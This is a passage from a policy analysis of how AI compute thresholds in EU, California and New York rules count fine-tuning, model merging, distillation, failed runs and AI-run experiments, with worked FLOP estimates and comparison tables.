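An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model, according to a California Assembly analysis. In its final form, it would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Because the compute threshold was fixed, it equalled 30 per cent of the compute of an original model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3 per cent for a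 model trained with 10^27.

### How much later training adds

The evidence is mixed on whether a modification has to be large to matter, as these rules assume. Preference tuning of Tülu 405B took about 1/80,000 of the compute used for the original training and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this gain marginal, but warn that such techniques can greatly improve specific abilities, including some that may matter for systemic risk.

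They also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of the original compute. A single test is weak evidence of general ability, and Erben and colleagues note that small models still seem less flexible across subjects than large ones.

Later training can also be much larger than it used to be. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to a Cursor vice president, about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base (Particle.news, *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*). *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own share of the compute for Composer 2.5 at 85 per cent.

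| Model and later training | Share of total compute | Size relative to the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, supervised fine-tuning | about 1% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1, post-training | about 20% | 0.25 |
| Composer 2, Cursor's training | about 75% | 3 |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's training | 85% | 5.7 |

The first two shares are from Erben and colleagues, who call the Llama figure an educated guess. The last column is calculated from the shares. The EU's threshold is 0.33 in that column, or a quarter of the combined total.

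By one rough estimate, DeepSeek-R1's post-training used slightly too little compute to meet the one-third test. If so, an outside company that had done the same work on the same base model would not have become a provider, even though the training greatly improved the model's reasoning. This suggests the threshold may be too high for reasoning training.

Cursor's additions were about 9 and 17 times the bar. Moonshot's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), mentions "continued pretraining" too, so the additions weren't all reinforcement learning. Cursor's post on Composer 2.5 describes both kinds of training. It is also unclear whether the shares include the compute for rollouts, the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning.

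We also can't infer from these shares what the largest developers do, because Cursor started from an existing model and trained heavily for one skill, while a leading laboratory does its own pre-training. Erben and colleagues found that most developers don't publish a breakdown by training stage. But the Composer models show that the Commission's test is now relevant to real cases.

Composer 2 may even have crossed the systemic-risk threshold. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If Kimi K2.5 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the standard formula gives 5.8×10^24 FLOP, which would make Composer 2's total about 2.3×10^25. With half as many tokens, the total would still be about 1.2×10^25. The token count is an assumption, and a model that can only write code might not count as general-purpose. Still, the example shows how another company's training can push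 a base model from below the threshold to above it.

A regulator might not learn of the connection from the release announcement. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi, and an outside developer found the link through an internal identifier, according to Particle.news. A Cursor co-founder later acknowledged the omission.

### Merged and reused weights

Developers can also combine existing models. They can merge several models by blending their parameters into one set, for example by averaging them. They can also use existing models as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its parts. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list reusing components and expanding an existing model among the ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold.

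The Commission's rule for the systemic-risk threshold includes the compute that trained any weights a developer combines or starts from. For merged models, Erben and colleagues would count a shared base once and add the compute unique to each version. For models that start from existing weights, which they call bootstrapped, they would count only the largest source model.

The difference can be large. Suppose a developer uses ten models to build a mixture-of-experts model, and leave aside any joint training afterwards:

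| Source models | Adding all ten totals | Counting a shared base once | Counting only the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trained separately, 9×10^24 each | 9×10^25 | 9×10^25 | 9×10^24 |
| Ten versions of one 6×10^24 base, with 3×10^23 added to each | 6.3×10^25 | 9×10^24 | 6.3×10^24 |

In the first row, the Commission's rule puts the model at nine times the EU threshold, while the maximum rule puts it below the threshold. In the second row, adding all ten totals would count the shared base ten times. The guidelines don't explicitly rule this out, though the natural reading is to count it once.

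Erben and colleagues defend the maximum rule by arguing that combining models draws on abilities they already have and doesn't necessarily create new ones. They concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if this happens. Their argument is reasonable for ten similar models but weaker if each model specialises in a different subject, because the combination can then do things that no single source model could. The Commission's rule is the more cautious first filter, though it may discourage developers from merging models even when the gain in capability is small.

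The Commission exempts public synthetic data but not weights that anyone can download. Casper and colleagues would exempt both. Under the Commission's rule, a small firm that merges two open models of 8×10^24 and 7×10^24 FLOP gets a model with a count of 1.5×10^25 FLOP, though the firm used almost no compute. But if the merger counts as a modification, the firm's compute is far below the one-third cutoff, so the firm isn't a provider under that test. In that case, the rules for counting compute and assigning responsibility again leave a model above the threshold that nobody has to report.

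### Judging the change itself

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed instead of the compute used to change it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes scoring the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences. A model that moved from scores of 3, 4, 2 and 5 to 4, 4.5, 2 and 5 would have changed by 1.5. The modified model would count as new if the total change exceeded some limit.

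This measure works well when several firms, such as A, B and C, modify a model in turn. If each firm's changes move the scores in the same direction, the effects add up, and a tester can compare Firm C's version directly with the original without knowing how much compute Firms A and B used. The measure would also detect a technique that uses little compute but greatly improves a model's general abilities.

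Broad ability scores can miss narrow changes. Fine-tuning that taught a model only about dangerous viruses might barely change its scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe comparing the two models' answers question by question, which can detect such changes but depends heavily on the choice of questions. They prefer the broad scores because the act defines general-purpose models by their range of tasks. But a narrow change may be what matters for systemic risk. Broad scores would also miss a model that had kept its abilities but become more willing to help with dangerous requests.

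The study sets no limit, which it treats as a policy decision. A company can measure new behaviour only after training, but it can estimate the compute in advance. The study therefore considers compute as a cheaper proxy, but only after experiments show that it predicts changes in behaviour for a given method. The Commission bases its one-third figure on an expectation of significant change and cites no such experiments.

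Frequent updates add to the cost of testing, because one version's results may not hold for the next. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) makes this point about the accuracy that providers of high-risk AI systems must declare, and describes how the US Food and Drug Administration handles retraining. The agency can approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes. Retraining that follows the plan and meets criteria set in advance needs no new submission.

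Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model. But a plan like the FDA's doesn't need that prediction, because the company can test the model after retraining it. An AI developer could agree with the regulator on a maximum change in behaviour and test each update against that limit before release. This would work better for a company that updates its own model every few months than for someone who downloads a model and modifies it once.

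## Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation passes on a model's abilities through its outputs, rather than through its weights as fine-tuning and merging do. The student model may contain none of the teacher's weights, so counting only the training compute that shaped the student's weights can leave out the model that took the most compute to train.

### Three costs

Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues both split the compute for training a student model on a teacher model's output into three parts: training the teacher, generating the output, and training the student. Training a model on human-written text involves only the last part.

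By the usual estimates, training takes six operations per active parameter per token and inference takes two. To compare the three parts, assume that the example's teacher has a trillion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the student has 50 billion active parameters, and the developer keeps a tenth of the teacher's output.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^12 × 3.3×10^13 | 2×10^26 |
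| Teacher writes 2 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^12 × 2×10^12 | 4×10^24 |
| Student learns from the 200 billion tokens kept | 6 × 5×10^10 × 2×10^11 | 6×10^22 |

The last figure is part of the student's 4.5×10^24 FLOP of pre-training. Generating the synthetic text took about 67 times as much compute as training the student on it, because the teacher is much larger than the student and the developer discarded nine-tenths of what the teacher generated.

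The example student relies on synthetic data more heavily than most known models. Generating that data took 89 per cent as much compute as pre-training the student. For Microsoft's phi-4, the figure was about 25 per cent, which Epoch AI still calls relatively extreme. At phi-4's ratio, the example's synthetic data would take 1.1×10^24 FLOP and the student's total would be 7.6×10^24 FLOP, below the EU's upper threshold. The compute used to run the teacher therefore matters mainly for models already close to a threshold, while the compute used to train the teacher can matter for almost any student.

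### Matching probabilities and copying text

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then software picks the next token. After "Tomorrow will be", a teacher model might give 60 per cent to "sunny", 30 per cent to "cloudy" and 10 per cent to "wet".

In distillation on output probabilities, the student learns to match all three numbers. If it trains on generated text instead, it sees only the word that the software picked, perhaps "sunny", and that example tells it nothing about how likely "cloudy" was. Both methods can reduce the same measure of error:

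error = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

Here p is the target probability, q is the student's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. When the student trains on the teacher's output probabilities, p is the teacher's probability for each word. When it trains on generated text, p is 1 for the word that appears and 0 for every other word. If the teacher continued the same sentence thousands of times, words would appear roughly in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so text can convey the same information with many more examples.

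Access to the teacher matters as much as efficiency. To train a student to match the teacher's probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's internal scores (logits), so it normally has to own the teacher or use an open model. To train on the teacher's text, it needs only the text, which it can buy or collect from web pages where others have posted it. Running the teacher takes a similar amount of compute either way, since reading a document and recording the probabilities takes about as many operations as writing one.

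### What each scheme counts

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Including discarded samples puts the example student above the EU's threshold. Counting only the tenth of the samples that the developer kept would add 4×10^23 FLOP, for a total of 6.9×10^24, while counting all of them brings the total to 1.05×10^25.

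Developers normally discard some of the synthetic data they generate. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a partly trained version write candidate answers, kept the best and mixed them with other material. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of training methods, reports that this produced about 800,000 samples for the next stage of training. A count of those samples would not show how many candidates DeepSeek had rejected.

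The Commission's exclusion of parent models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it covers a model that learns from its own earlier outputs. Read literally, the exclusion would let the developer of such a model leave out the model's original training. That can't be the intention, because the same guidelines require developers to count everything that directly contributes to parameter updates.

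Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if anyone can access the data, and the guidelines don't make this depend on who generated it. The example developer could therefore bring the student's count back down to 6.5×10^24 FLOP by publishing its dataset. The guidelines don't specify how early it would have to publish, or whether it would have to include the rejected samples. Publishing would lower the count without changing the student's capabilities, though it would also give competitors the dataset.

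Erben and colleagues don't count reusable text, whether private or public. They do count "knowledge distillation with a teacher that provides soft labels", meaning output probabilities. If the teacher's weights are frozen, only the compute used to run it counts. If two models train together and each improves the other, the training compute for both counts.

Under this scheme, the choice of technique can determine the result. The student would total 6.5×10^24 FLOP if the example developer spent its 4×10^24 FLOP on text, but 1.05×10^25 if it spent the same amount on output probabilities. This difference is also hard to reconcile with the study's own test, which is whether the material depends on the student's current state. A frozen teacher's probabilities for a fixed set of web pages don't depend on the student, and a developer could store them and train ten students on them. The probabilities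 depend on the student only when the teacher scores text that the student wrote. The study lists the treatment of distillation as an unresolved problem.

Casper and colleagues count all three costs, except for open resources that others released before the project began.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the developer's own teacher | No | Only if the two models train each other | Yes |
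| Running it to write private text | Yes, with discarded samples | No | Yes |
| Running it to calculate probabilities for the student | Yes, under the general rule | Yes | Yes |
| Public synthetic data from others | No | No | No |
| Training the student | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Example student, without experiments** | **1.05×10^25** | **6.5×10^24** | **2.1×10^26** |

The Commission's guidelines don't mention output probabilities, so that entry is an inference from its rule that everything contributing to capabilities counts unless it is on the list of exclusions.

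None of these rules fits every use of a teacher. Epoch AI cites Kimi K2, whose developers used models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers use models to filter data or judge its quality. A teacher that only sorts web pages into good and bad generates no training text, but it still affects what the student learns.

### What the $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 left out

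The best-known dispute over a teacher model's cost concerns DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each, and states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. Post-training took about 5,000 of the chip-hours, or 0.2 per cent.

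Casper and colleagues use the $5.576 million figure for V3 to show how narrow accounting can mislead. V3 learned from R1, which they describe as a more powerful model, and the figure didn't include R1's training. They conclude that V3's true cost was "much greater", but they don't mention that DeepSeek had built R1 from an early version of V3.

The release dates make the order confusing, because DeepSeek published its paper on V3 a month before *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The survey of training methods establishes part of the sequence: DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, by applying reinforcement learning to the V3 base model. The rest comes from the V3 report, which Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, quotes as stating that post-training distilled reasoning "from the DeepSeek-R1 series of models". The most likely order is therefore:

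1. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base.
2. It used reinforcement learning to turn V3-Base into a reasoning model of the R1 series.
3. It used that model's outputs to finish training V3.

On this account, the $5.576 million already includes most of the teacher's cost, since teacher and student share their pre-training. Adding R1's full cost would count V3-Base twice. The figure leaves out R1's additional training and the cost of generating its outputs. Epoch AI puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. Adding a fifth to $5.576 million gives about $6.7 million, not including the cost of running the teacher.

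Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reports that V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Adding R1-Zero's reinforcement learning brings the total to about 3.9×10^24. Mistakenly counting V3-Base twice would give 7.2×10^24. All three figures are below the EU's upper threshold.

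Which model taught V3 is uncertain. The report refers only to a series, so the teacher could have been an earlier version built on an older base, whose pre-training would be a separate cost. If the teacher was built on V3-Base, its omitted training was modest, and a much higher true cost would have to come mainly from research and experiments. Interconnects similarly objects that the figure covers only the last training run and shouldn't be used to estimate what frontier models cost.

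Casper and colleagues' broader point still holds, because the modest amount of missing compute produced a large gain in ability. Epoch AI reports that R1-Zero scored 10 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. V3 could gain some of that ability from such a model's outputs, while its own post-training took 0.2 per cent of the reported chip-hours.

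### How much ability a student inherits

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3 per cent of the compute used to train its teacher. Counting only DistilBERT's own training would therefore miss nearly all of the compute behind its abilities. But both models were tiny by current standards, and researchers tested them on a limited range of language tasks.

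In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) gathered more examples and concluded that reusing models can reduce the compute needed for a given ability by up to about a factor of ten. Their evidence varies in strength. In the comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Several of the larger ratios compare a student's size or compute with its teacher's. Orca, for instance, learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but that would be a tenfold saving only if Orca were as capable as ChatGPT.

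In a reinforcement learning experiment, a student trained with several specialised teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, then exceeded that agent's final performance by 42 per cent. Students can therefore keep improving after their teachers stop helping, so a teacher's ability doesn't always limit the student's.

Nearly all of these measurements predate 2025. Distillation has spread since then, but the evidence from newer models doesn't show how much ability passes to the student. Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and Epoch AI describes distillation as increasingly standard among leading developers because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI also acknowledges that how much each source of compute contributes to a model's abilities is poorly understood. A saving of 2.5 to 10 times is a reasonable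 working range, but it hasn't been measured in current models.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed and later removed a rule that directly addressed the teacher models used in distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by distilling such a model, if its own compute cost was above $5 million.

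The act calculated compute cost by pricing the final training run at average US cloud rates. At the rental price used earlier, $1 for 7.2×10^17 FLOP, the example's teacher would cost about $280 million. The student would cost $9 million, or a little over $6 million if only pre-training counts as the final run. Both estimates for the student exceed $5 million, so it would probably have been a frontier model despite using less than a tenth of 10^26 operations.

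The clause covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with given answers, so a student that learned by reinforcement learning with a larger model as judge might have fallen outside it. The student also had to be smaller than its teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and a developer could dispute the second condition. Because the teacher had to meet the main definition itself, a model distilled from a student was not covered. The act placed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small firm that distilled someone else's model would have made a frontier model without taking on any duties.

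According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed this version on 19 December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause.

Under the replacement in New York State Senate (2026), compute counts the same way as in California, including compute used for later modifications to an existing model. A student trained from newly initialized weights isn't naturally read as a modification of its teacher, so the example student counts as 6.5×10^24 operations, far below 10^26.

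The amendment still lets a developer train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student below the threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos had described. New York requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a frontier model available to others. The teacher is unreleased and the student isn't a frontier model, so neither needs a report. Large frontier developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but those summaries are exempt from public disclosure requests and concern the teacher, not the student that customers use.

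### Dividing the teacher or counting it in full

If a regulator counts a teacher's training compute, it still has to decide how much to add to each student's total. Full attribution adds all of it, which brings the example student's total to about 2.1×10^26 FLOP.

Dividing the teacher's training equally among its students gives

student's total = (2×10^26 ÷ number of students) + 1.05×10^25

| Students sharing the teacher | Teacher's compute assigned to each | Example student's total |
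|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×10^26 | 2.1×10^26 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 1.1×10^26 |
| 3 | 6.7×10^25 | 7.7×10^25 |
| 40 | 5×10^24 | 1.6×10^25 |

With a third student, the example model drops below California's 10^26 threshold, even though the model itself hasn't changed and the developer now distributes three capable models instead of one. Dividing compute among students therefore gives developers an incentive to make more of them, although more students generally mean more ways for something to go wrong.

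The extra students needn't be useful. A developer could train 39 trivial ones with 10^21 FLOP each, in total less than 1 per cent of the compute already used to produce the real one. Dividing according to how much text each student received would prevent this, but a student's share would again shrink as the teacher generated more text for others.

The total would also change over time. The first student would count as 2.1×10^26 FLOP until the developer made other students, so it could lose its frontier status months after release.

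ISO 14044 requires the allocated shares of a burden to add up to the whole, which matters when someone will sum them. But a regulator applying a threshold looks at one model at a time, and using a teacher model to train 40 students doesn't divide its knowledge among them. Attributing the teacher's full compute to each student therefore better suits a threshold meant to track capability. This conclusion is inferred from the purpose of thresholds, and none of these laws states it as a rule.

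Fully attributed totals are unsuitable for any purpose that requires adding them up, because each one includes the teacher's compute. With 40 students like the example, the real compute is the teacher's plus 40 times 1.05×10^25, or 6.2×10^26 FLOP. Adding up the 40 fully attributed totals gives 8.4×10^27, nearly 14 times too much. A government estimating national compute use or charging developers a fee per operation would have to count the teacher only once, as would a regulator using compute to measure a developer's resources.

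### Small and weak students

The obvious objection to full attribution is that it treats every student as if it were as capable as its teacher. A developer might use the example's teacher to write 100 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model that runs on a phone and may barely be able to hold a conversation. Training that model takes 6×10^20 FLOP, but full attribution raises its total to just over 2×10^26, about twice California's threshold.

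The example student is a more instructive test because it isn't obviously weak. Its own training took 6.5×10^24 FLOP. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 to 10, the student should be about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 1.6×10^25 to 6.5×10^25 FLOP. That range is above the EU's upper threshold and below California's. Full attribution gives 2.1×10^26 FLOP, 32 times the student's own training compute, so it probably greatly overstates this student's ability. Dividing the teacher's compute among 40 students gives a figure at the bottom of the range, but only because the example has 40 students.

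Full attribution is thus a defensible way to decide which models to examine, though it can greatly overstate what they are able to do. How much that matters depends on the duties that follow. In New York, a frontier developer's basic transparency report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and the developer can include it in documents it already publishes. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Applying these requirements to some weak student models would waste a little effort, but it would be much harder to justify applying the EU's heavier systemic-risk duties to every student model small enough to run on a phone.

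Pistillo and Villalobos propose two simpler alternatives. One is to cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. This gives nearly the same results as full attribution, including for the phone model, but a developer that bought the outputs would need to learn only whether the teacher was above the threshold, not its exact compute. The other is to lower the threshold about tenfold for students, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. This requires no information about the teacher's size and does not cover the phone model, but it would cover a fairly ordinary model that had learned from a weak teacher.

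Combining the two would remove most of the unwanted cases. A student would count as a frontier model only if its compute plus its teacher's exceeded the threshold and its own compute exceeded a tenth of the threshold. If distillation cuts the compute needed tenfold, a student below that floor shouldn't match an ordinary model at the threshold. The floor would serve the same purpose as the $5 million in New York's original clause, which bought about 3.6×10^24 FLOP at the price used above, but it would stay fixed in FLOP as chips became cheaper. This combination is an inference from their proposals, and the tenth is only as reliable as the evidence for the tenfold saving.

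With a floor, the regulator still has to decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but at a lower threshold. In California the floor would be 10^25 operations, and the example student falls below it without that compute (6.5×10^24) and above it with that compute (1.05×10^25). The regulator would also have to apply the floor to all the training behind the student's weights, not just the last run. Otherwise a developer could download a strong open model, train it briefly on the teacher's outputs, and present the result as a small student.

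## Failed runs, experiments and safety work

Developers use a lot of computation that does not train the parameters of the model they release. Some of it still improves the model by helping them choose a design or pick the best of several attempts. Failed runs and research include at least five activities, and the case for counting them is stronger for some than for others.

### What the final model owes to each activity

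One way to sort these activities is to ask whether the final model would have been the same without them.

Training runs can crash when chips or software fail, so developers save the model's state at intervals. After a crash, they return to the last saved state and repeat the lost steps. The training up to that state is part of the final model and counts under any rule, so the only question is whether to count the lost steps. The model would be practically the same without them, and they can be a small share of the run. If a developer saves the state 100 times during a run of 3×10^24 FLOP, and the run crashes ten times, always midway between two saves, the lost steps total 1.5×10^23 FLOP, or 5 per cent of the run.

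An abandoned branch also starts from a saved state. Halfway through a run, a developer might try two mixes of text for the second half and drop the worse one. The final model would have been the same if the developer had tried only the better mix.

Other developers complete several full runs and keep the best model. The discarded runs don't affect that model's parameters, but they give the developer more models to choose from, so the one it keeps is better on average than the result of a single run.

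Small experiments before the main run guide the model's design. Without them, the developer would have built a different and probably worse model. The same is true of basic research, except that developers may use its results in many models over several years.

| Activity | Would the final model be the same without it? | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
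| Steps lost in a crash | Practically yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Abandoned branch | Yes, if the developer had picked the other branch anyway | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Rejected full runs | Yes, if the developer had happened to do only the best run | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Small design experiments | No | No | No, if they help only through human lessons | Yes |
| Basic research | No | No | No, on the same condition | Grey area |

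The last three columns show whether each scheme counts the activity. The entries for crashes are inferences from the general rules.

Erben and colleagues justify leaving out abandoned work by comparing its lessons to insights from earlier research, which every new model draws on but nobody counts toward its compute. The comparison works best when developers publish what they learn, since a secret experiment mainly helps the company that ran it. But they also note that, among the makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods.

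A better argument for excluding failed runs, which the study doesn't make, is that the number of failures depends on luck and skill. If failed runs counted, a developer that needed ten attempts would report more compute than one that built an identical model on its first attempt, although the second is probably the more capable company.

Casper and colleagues want to count all the compute a developer actually uses, even multiplications by zero that it could in theory have skipped. Under a narrower rule, a company that trains, tests and retrains until a model meets its specification could exclude every attempt but the last as a discarded branch. They concede that basic research is a grey area, because no company keeps its research projects completely separate. To address this, they would make developers justify each omission in an itemised report.

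### Choosing the best of several runs

A developer might complete five runs of 3×10^24 FLOP each and release the best model. Counting only that model's run gives 3×10^24 FLOP, but counting all five gives 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's upper threshold.

The European Commission doesn't address this case, and its guidelines support both answers. They count discarded synthetic samples because the developer needed them all to find the best ones, and the same reasoning applies to discarded runs. The exemption for human lessons doesn't clearly apply, since the five runs produced a finished model as well as a lesson. But the guidelines also start a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run, so a developer could argue that its five runs produced five models, each with its own count of 3×10^24 FLOP.

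For a threshold meant to track capability, neither total is quite right. If the runs' test scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For runs that differ only in their random starting values, the standard deviation might be half a point, so choosing the best would add about 0.6 points. For runs with very different designs, it might be five points, and choosing the best would add almost six. Doubling the number of runs to ten raises the expected advantage only to 1.54 standard deviations. One well-designed run of 1.5×10^25 FLOP would therefore normally produce a better model than the best of five similar small ones.

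The developer can also stop weak runs early. If it stops four of the five runs a fifth of the way through training, those four use a combined 2.4×10^24 FLOP. All five runs then total 5.4×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

### How factories account for scrap

Life cycle assessment supports counting the rejected runs. Because ISO 14044 assigns no burden to waste, the products that pass inspection carry the burden of those that fail:

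burden per good product = burden per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If a foundry makes 100 castings, emits 10 kg for each, and rejects 20, the 1,000 kg of emissions are divided among the 80 good castings, or 12.5 kg each. By the same formula, if each run uses 3×10^24 FLOP and one in five succeeds, the successful run is assigned 3×10^24 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

The comparison is weaker in that a developer makes only a few full runs, so its rejection rate in a given year may reflect little more than luck. A foundry makes thousands of castings, so its rejection rate is fairly stable and indicates the resources needed to make a good one.

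If the foundry sells imperfect castings at a discount, they become products and take a share of the burden. A developer could likewise release its four weaker models and claim that none of its runs was waste, so that each of the five models counted as 3×10^24 FLOP. A regulator could prevent this by counting every run the developer chose from, whether or not it released the others. This form of full attribution is an inference from the foundry case, not an existing rule.

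Product studies generally treat research and development as company overhead and leave it out. A car's footprint may include the steel trimmed from its door panels, but seldom the prototypes engineers tested years earlier. The same approach for AI would count rejected full runs but not small experiments or basic research. The regulator would need to define a full run by size, for example as any run that used at least half as much compute as the run that produced the chosen model. Otherwise a developer could stop each rejected run just before the end and call it an experiment.

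### How much compute goes to experiments

Leaving out experiments and other research excludes most of what AI companies spend on developing models. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models:

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total for each $1 spent on final runs |
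|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The last column is calculated from the shares. Experiments account for only part of the remaining spending.

These estimates have wide margins of error. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's final-run spending went on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The reports put research compute at $1 billion, spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI took this to mean two years, and therefore $2 billion of actual spending. The share spent on final runs would be 12 per cent if the actual figure was $1 billion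 and 8 per cent if it was $3 billion, so the broad finding doesn't depend on that assumption.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of FLOP. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix errors, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. If a research dollar bought half as many, a company that spent 10 per cent of its money on final runs would have used about 18 per cent of its FLOP on them.

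More recent figures of this kind are hard to find. In 2026, Epoch AI still cited its 2024 estimate for OpenAI in a note on companies' chip use, although OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

If experiments always made up the same share of the total, counting them would have the same effect as lowering the threshold. But the ratio of total spending to final-run spending was more than twice as high at OpenAI as at MiniMax. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, though only MiniMax's figures fit this explanation. If they are right, counting experiments would give a follower a lower total than a leader for an equally capable model.

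### When AI agents run the experiments

The European Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This wording assumes that a person reads the results of an experiment and decides what to change. That was not always true even before AI agents, because developers had long used software to search for good training settings automatically. Agents now do much more of the reading and deciding.

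Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means that the AI does most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude assess how far AI had automated them, so Claude was partly assessing its own work.

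A study from April 2026 shows that AI agents can already choose and interpret experiments without close direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a safety research problem. They closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, and success on one problem with a clear score is weak evidence about research in general.

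If an agent runs an experiment and a researcher uses the result to change a model's design, the Commission's exemption still seems to apply. If the agent itself changes the training code, no human needs to learn anything, and the experiment counts on a literal reading of the exemption. Whether the experiment counts is less clear when an agent recommends a change and a person approves it without studying the evidence.

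The difference could move a model across the threshold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work used about 12 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026. If the same share of the example model's 3×10^25 FLOP of experiments lost the exemption because AI rather than people read the results, 3.6×10^24 FLOP would enter the count. The count for a version of the model trained without synthetic data would then rise from 6.5×10^24 to 1.01×10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's upper threshold.

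Developers could keep the exemption by having an employee sign off on each result. This might improve oversight if the employee reviewed the work carefully, but a regulator couldn't easily tell whether they had.

A more consistent rule would depend on what the developer reuses from the experiment in the model. If the developer reuses only a choice of method, the experiment wouldn't count, whether a person or an agent made the choice. If the developer reuses weights or private data, the compute used to produce them would count under the Commission's existing rules for each. This rule is an inference, and it has a serious drawback, because it would exempt most automated research just as that research may be becoming a larger source of progress.

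METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration over the past year to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once the growth in compute for experiments is taken into account, using a model in which

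software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

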